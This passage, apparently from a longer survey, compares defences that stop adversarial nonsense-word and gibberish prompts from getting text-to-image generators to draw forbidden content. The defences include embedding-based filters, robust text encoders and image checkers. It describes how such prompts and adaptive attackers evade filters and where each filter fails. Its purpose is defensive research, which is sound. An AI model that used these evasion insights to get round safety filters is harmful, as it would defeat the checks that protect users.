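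The argument can fail if the filter uses only the pooled embedding and the generator uses the per-token embeddings. Take a prompt for a stone wall in a quiet garden, with a nonsense word for the thing on top of the wall. Most of the prompt is about the garden, so its pooled embedding might score only 0.48 against "bird". The vector at the nonsense word's position might score 0.80, and Stable Diffusion's drawing network can draw on that vector when it fills in the top of the wall. A filter with a threshold of 0.70 would allow the prompt, and the picture would contain a bird. (These scores are invented too.)

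If the filter and the generator use different encoders, the string might score 0.74 in one and 0.20 in the other. The explanations for when a string should work in other generators also apply to filters, so a string that works in many generators should also be easier for many filters to catch. The high bypass rates in *MacPrompt* suggest that existing text filters do not reliably benefit from this.

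Liu and colleagues found that a plain CLIP similarity score was right for only 50.4% of prompts with the searched text, no better than guessing, even though the program had chosen that text to preserve the embedding. This seems to contradict the shared-encoder argument, but the score was right for only 62.8% of prompts that named the concept. Each forbidden prompt had a harmless partner with nearly the same wording, so the rest of the sentence probably affected the score more than the one word that made the prompt forbidden. The embedding can contain the information a filter needs even when a single similarity score doesn't reflect it.

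### Comparing the part of the prompt that matters

Latent Guard, a filter built by Liu and colleagues, adds a small trained layer to the generator's CLIP text encoder. The layer takes the per-token embeddings of the prompt and of one concept from a list of forbidden concepts. It uses cross-attention to give more weight to the prompt tokens relevant to that concept, then combines them into a single vector. The filter blocks the prompt if that vector is close enough to the concept's own vector. It repeats the comparison for every concept on the list.

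In the garden example, when the concept is "bird", the layer should give most of the weight to the nonsense word and little to "stone" or "quiet". Training encourages this by pulling each forbidden prompt towards its concept and pushing the nearly identical harmless version away.

These are the shares of prompts that each method classified correctly in the test that also included the word list:

| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Computer-searched text |
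|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Language model as classifier | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

Latent Guard lost only about four percentage points when searched text replaced the concept's name. Liu and colleagues trained a version with a simpler layer to test whether attention to individual tokens was responsible. They measured how often a randomly chosen forbidden prompt scored closer to a listed concept than a randomly chosen harmless prompt did. For searched text, this happened 81.8% of the time with the simpler version and 90.8% with the full version. For prompts that named the concept, the figures were 97.5% and 98.5%. Attention to individual tokens therefore matters most for prompts with unreadable text, as the garden example would suggest.

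The language model did even better on searched text than on prompts that named the concept. The harmless half of the prompts was the same in both cases, so the model must have blocked about 24 percentage points more of the prompts with unreadable text than of those that named the concept. It may have treated the gibberish itself as suspicious, in which case it would probably also block harmless gibberish. The test cannot show whether it would, because its harmless prompts were in ordinary English.

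Latent Guard is fast and uses little memory. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts took about a millisecond and 13 megabytes of memory, while the language model took 0.383 seconds. The service can also add a concept without retraining. But the filter depends on a thorough list of concepts. On a separate collection of prompts, its accuracy fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it.

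With an accuracy of 82.9%, Latent Guard still makes about one mistake in six. The test also favoured Latent Guard, because the program had searched for text that would work on the same encoder the filter uses. The test did not include macaronic words or a generator with a different encoder.

### Turning the embedding back into words

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GuardT2I*, built a filter that translates the prompt's embedding back into plain text and then checks the translation. They gave a language model access to the embeddings from Stable Diffusion's text encoder and trained it on 10 million captions to reproduce each caption from its embedding. The training required no examples of adversarial prompts.

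An ordinary prompt should come back almost unchanged, as "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" did, word for word. A nonsense word that produces birds might come back as "a small bird on a branch". The filter first checks the translation for listed words, so it would find "bird" if that word were listed. Another model then measures how similar the translation is to the original prompt. In Yang and colleagues' examples, ordinary prompts scored 0.90 or more and adversarial ones 0.37 or less.

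The GuardT2I paper tested its filter on six collections of adversarial prompts, some written by people and others found by computer. GuardT2I ranked an adversarial prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one 96.77% of the time on average, compared with 91.51% for OpenAI's moderation service. (The paper's text gives 98.36% as the average, but its table gives that figure for only one of the six collections.) To catch 95% of the adversarial prompts, GuardT2I had to block 19.26% of the ordinary ones on average, ranging from 0.35% for the easiest collection to 41.67% for the hardest.

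Most of this performance came from the similarity check. On four of the collections, the word list alone ranked prompts correctly 59.65% of the time, the similarity check alone 94.60%, and the two together 95.58%. Relying on the similarity check is a problem for harmless nonsense words, because a mismatch shows only that the prompt is unusual. The invented place name "Woldenbüchel" might come back as "a village in Germany" and fail the check, even though the picture would be harmless.

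Yang and colleagues found false alarms for rare terms. They consider these less harmful because the generator draws such terms poorly anyway. This argument is weak for words like "Woldenbüchel", which DALL-E 2 drew well.

Their test of attackers who know how the filter works supports the shared-encoder argument. As the attackers put more effort into evading GuardT2I, the share of their prompts that got past it rose from 33% to 71%, but the share of those prompts that still produced a forbidden picture fell from 36% to about 13%. At most 16% of attempts both evaded the filter and produced a forbidden picture, or 24% when the attackers used twice as much computation. Evading the filter and getting the desired picture evidently conflict when both depend on the same embedding.

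The filter took 0.059 seconds, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 17.8 seconds to generate an image on the same hardware. The filter can run at the same time as the generator and stop it early, so users with ordinary prompts wait no longer than they would without the filter.

A service that uses a language model to rewrite prompts could get a similar benefit by filtering the rewritten text, because the model may have replaced a nonsense word with an ordinary one. According to *DiSCO* (2026), rewriting often neutralises prompts whose unsafe intent is explicit. A nonsense word doesn't make the intent explicit, so the model would first have to interpret the word.

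### Newer filters and the cost of false alarms

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, tested GuardT2I again and found that it blocked far more ordinary prompts than Yang and colleagues had reported. It allowed only 27.17% of the ordinary captions from one collection and 52.34% from another. The paper does not explain the difference, but a threshold that suits one collection of captions may be far too strict for another.

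Qi and colleagues' own filter, SafeGuider, is a small classifier. Its only input is the vector at the closing marker, which CLIP uses for its pooled embedding. They trained it on about 80% of a set of 19,860 prompts. Some were ordinary captions, some were harmful prompts in readable language, and 2,000 contained strange symbols and fragments that a program had selected.

The unreadable prompts were the easiest to recognise. Their embeddings were 0.993 from those of ordinary captions on a measure of distance between groups, compared with 0.496 for the readable harmful prompts. SafeGuider missed at most 1.12% of the unreadable prompts in any test and at most 5.48% of the readable ones. Gibberish may easily get past a word list but still be easy to detect with a filter that uses embeddings.

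This finding may not apply to a macaronic word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. The computer-searched prompts were entirely or almost entirely gibberish, whereas a single macaronic word might change the final vector only slightly. SafeGuider also discards the per-token detail that helped Latent Guard. Qi and colleagues did not test macaronic words.

SafeGuider blocked only 0.70% of the ordinary captions in one collection and 0.15% in another. Small differences in this rate matter because most people ask for harmless pictures. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were forbidden, a filter with GuardT2I's average results would catch 95 of them but also block about 19,200 harmless prompts, so only about one in 200 blocked prompts would be forbidden. A filter with SafeGuider's worst results would also catch about 95 but block only about 700 harmless prompts, so about one in eight blocked prompts would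 be forbidden. However, the captions in these tests described ordinary scenes, so harmless prompts with invented names could be blocked much more often.

SafeGuider also reduces the harm from a false alarm. It removes tokens from the prompt until the embedding counts as safe, keeping as much of the original meaning as it can, instead of refusing the prompt. If it wrongly flagged an invented name in a prompt for a garden, the user would probably still get a garden. The whole process added about 12 seconds to the 65 seconds that Qi and colleagues' generator took to make a picture.

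They also adapted the filter to FLUX.1, a newer generator that uses both CLIP and the language model T5. The CLIP part worked as it was, but they had to retrain the classifier for T5. On one collection, the share of successful attacks fell from 96.43% to 0.41%. The shared-encoder approach can therefore work beyond CLIP, but developers have to adapt the filter when the encoder changes.

Researchers still use Latent Guard and GuardT2I as benchmarks. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives average attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 of 27.90% for Latent Guard, 5.86% for GuardT2I and 0.52% for a newer defence called DES. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the two filters, because an attack on them counts as successful if the prompt gets through, even if the resulting picture is harmless. An attack on DES counts only if a detector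 finds forbidden content in the picture.

### Encoders that tolerate small changes

If changing one letter moves a prompt's embedding a long way, a filter that depends on the embedding may miss a misspelled word. *Robustness in Both Domains* describes a way to retrain CLIP's text encoder against this. For each caption S, the training program looks for a one-character change that moves the embedding as far as possible. It then adjusts the encoder to reduce

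|f(S) − g(S′)|²,

where f is the original encoder, g is the new one and S′ is the altered caption. The new encoder should thus give "a bjrd on a fence" nearly the same embedding that the old one gave "a bird on a fence".

The program first tries a space at each of 50 randomly chosen positions to find the most sensitive one, then tries 50 random characters there. It must not create a new English word, because an encoder that ignores too many differences in spelling, such as that between "bard" and "bird", also loses differences in meaning. In one comparison, accuracy at recognising pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without this restriction.

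The researchers had CLIP sort news articles by topic while a program changed one character to cause a mistake. The new text encoder raised accuracy under this attack from 44.7% to 60.1%, but accuracy at recognising ordinary pictures fell from 76.4% to 73.4%. In another test, CLIP had to find the right picture for a caption after an attacker had changed two characters. When both the text and image encoders had been trained this way, the right picture came first 40.2% of the time, up from 30.7%. The new encoder is the same size as the old one, so the extra computation is in training.

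This helps most against nonsense words that are one or two letters away from a real word. A macaronic word differs from every real word by many letters, and the researchers did not study changes to whole tokens because such changes often alter the meaning. Their results therefore don't show that the encoder would resist composed nonsense words.

The new encoder could even make a keyword filter less effective. When the researchers put their encoders into the generator Stable Diffusion XL, pictures from altered captions matched the original captions better than before. A generator with such an encoder would draw a bird from "bjrd" more reliably, but a filter that blocks only the word "bird" would still let the prompt through. The service benefits only if its filter also uses the more tolerant encoder.

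The retraining may help filters like GuardT2I too. The researchers recovered 46.4% of the words in captions from the embeddings of one retrained encoder, compared with 34.4% for the original version. They used a search program, whereas GuardT2I uses a trained language model, so the improvement for GuardT2I could be larger or smaller.

### Checking the finished picture

A filter that checks the picture does not have to interpret the prompt. If a nonsense word produces a picture of a bird, a program that recognises birds can block it. Millière suggests either a dedicated image classifier or a system that finds the words whose CLIP embeddings best match the picture and compares them with a list of blocked words. For a picture of a sparrow, the matching words might include "sparrow" and "bird", even though neither was in the prompt.

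The results in *MacPrompt* support this approach. For cats, dogs, cars and birds, pictures generated from macaronic words clustered tightly with those generated from the ordinary words. A classifier that recognises one kind of picture should therefore recognise the other.

In practice, image classifiers miss many forbidden pictures. Qi and colleagues tested the safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion, which replaces forbidden pictures with black ones. Across nine collections of adversarial prompts, it failed to block between 7.37% and 93.64% of the prompts, with the highest rate on a collection about violence. These figures probably overstate its mistakes because they count every prompt the checker allowed, even though some of the pictures may have been harmless. The checker also blocked 2.3% and 0.6% of the pictures from two collections of ordinary captions.

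Some pictures are objectionable only because they combine things that are harmless separately. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) tested existing filters on such pictures. Stable Diffusion's checker failed to detect them, another image detector found 0.60%, and two broader detectors, LLaVA Guard and Q16, found 46.86% and 52.93%. Combining Q16 with a classifier that checks the prompt raised the figure to 92.10%. That gain might be much smaller for nonsense words, because they would give the prompt classifier less information.

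Image checks take little extra time if they block few pictures. Yang and colleagues emphasise that their text filter responds about 300 times faster than Stable Diffusion's checker, but that comparison includes the 17.8 seconds needed to generate the picture. The check itself took only 0.129 seconds. Every permitted prompt requires the generation time anyway, so that time is wasted only when the checker blocks the result. If the checker blocks one picture in a hundred, the wasted generation time averages less than 0.2 seconds per request.

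A service can also inspect a picture during generation and repaint any part it flags, as the system described in *GuardPaint* (2026) does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the system reduced the success rates of two kinds of attack from 8.25% to 1.94% and from 7.00% to 1.79%. On the newer generator FLUX.1-dev, one attack's success rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. With newer generators of this type, early repainting sometimes left blurred or incoherent areas.
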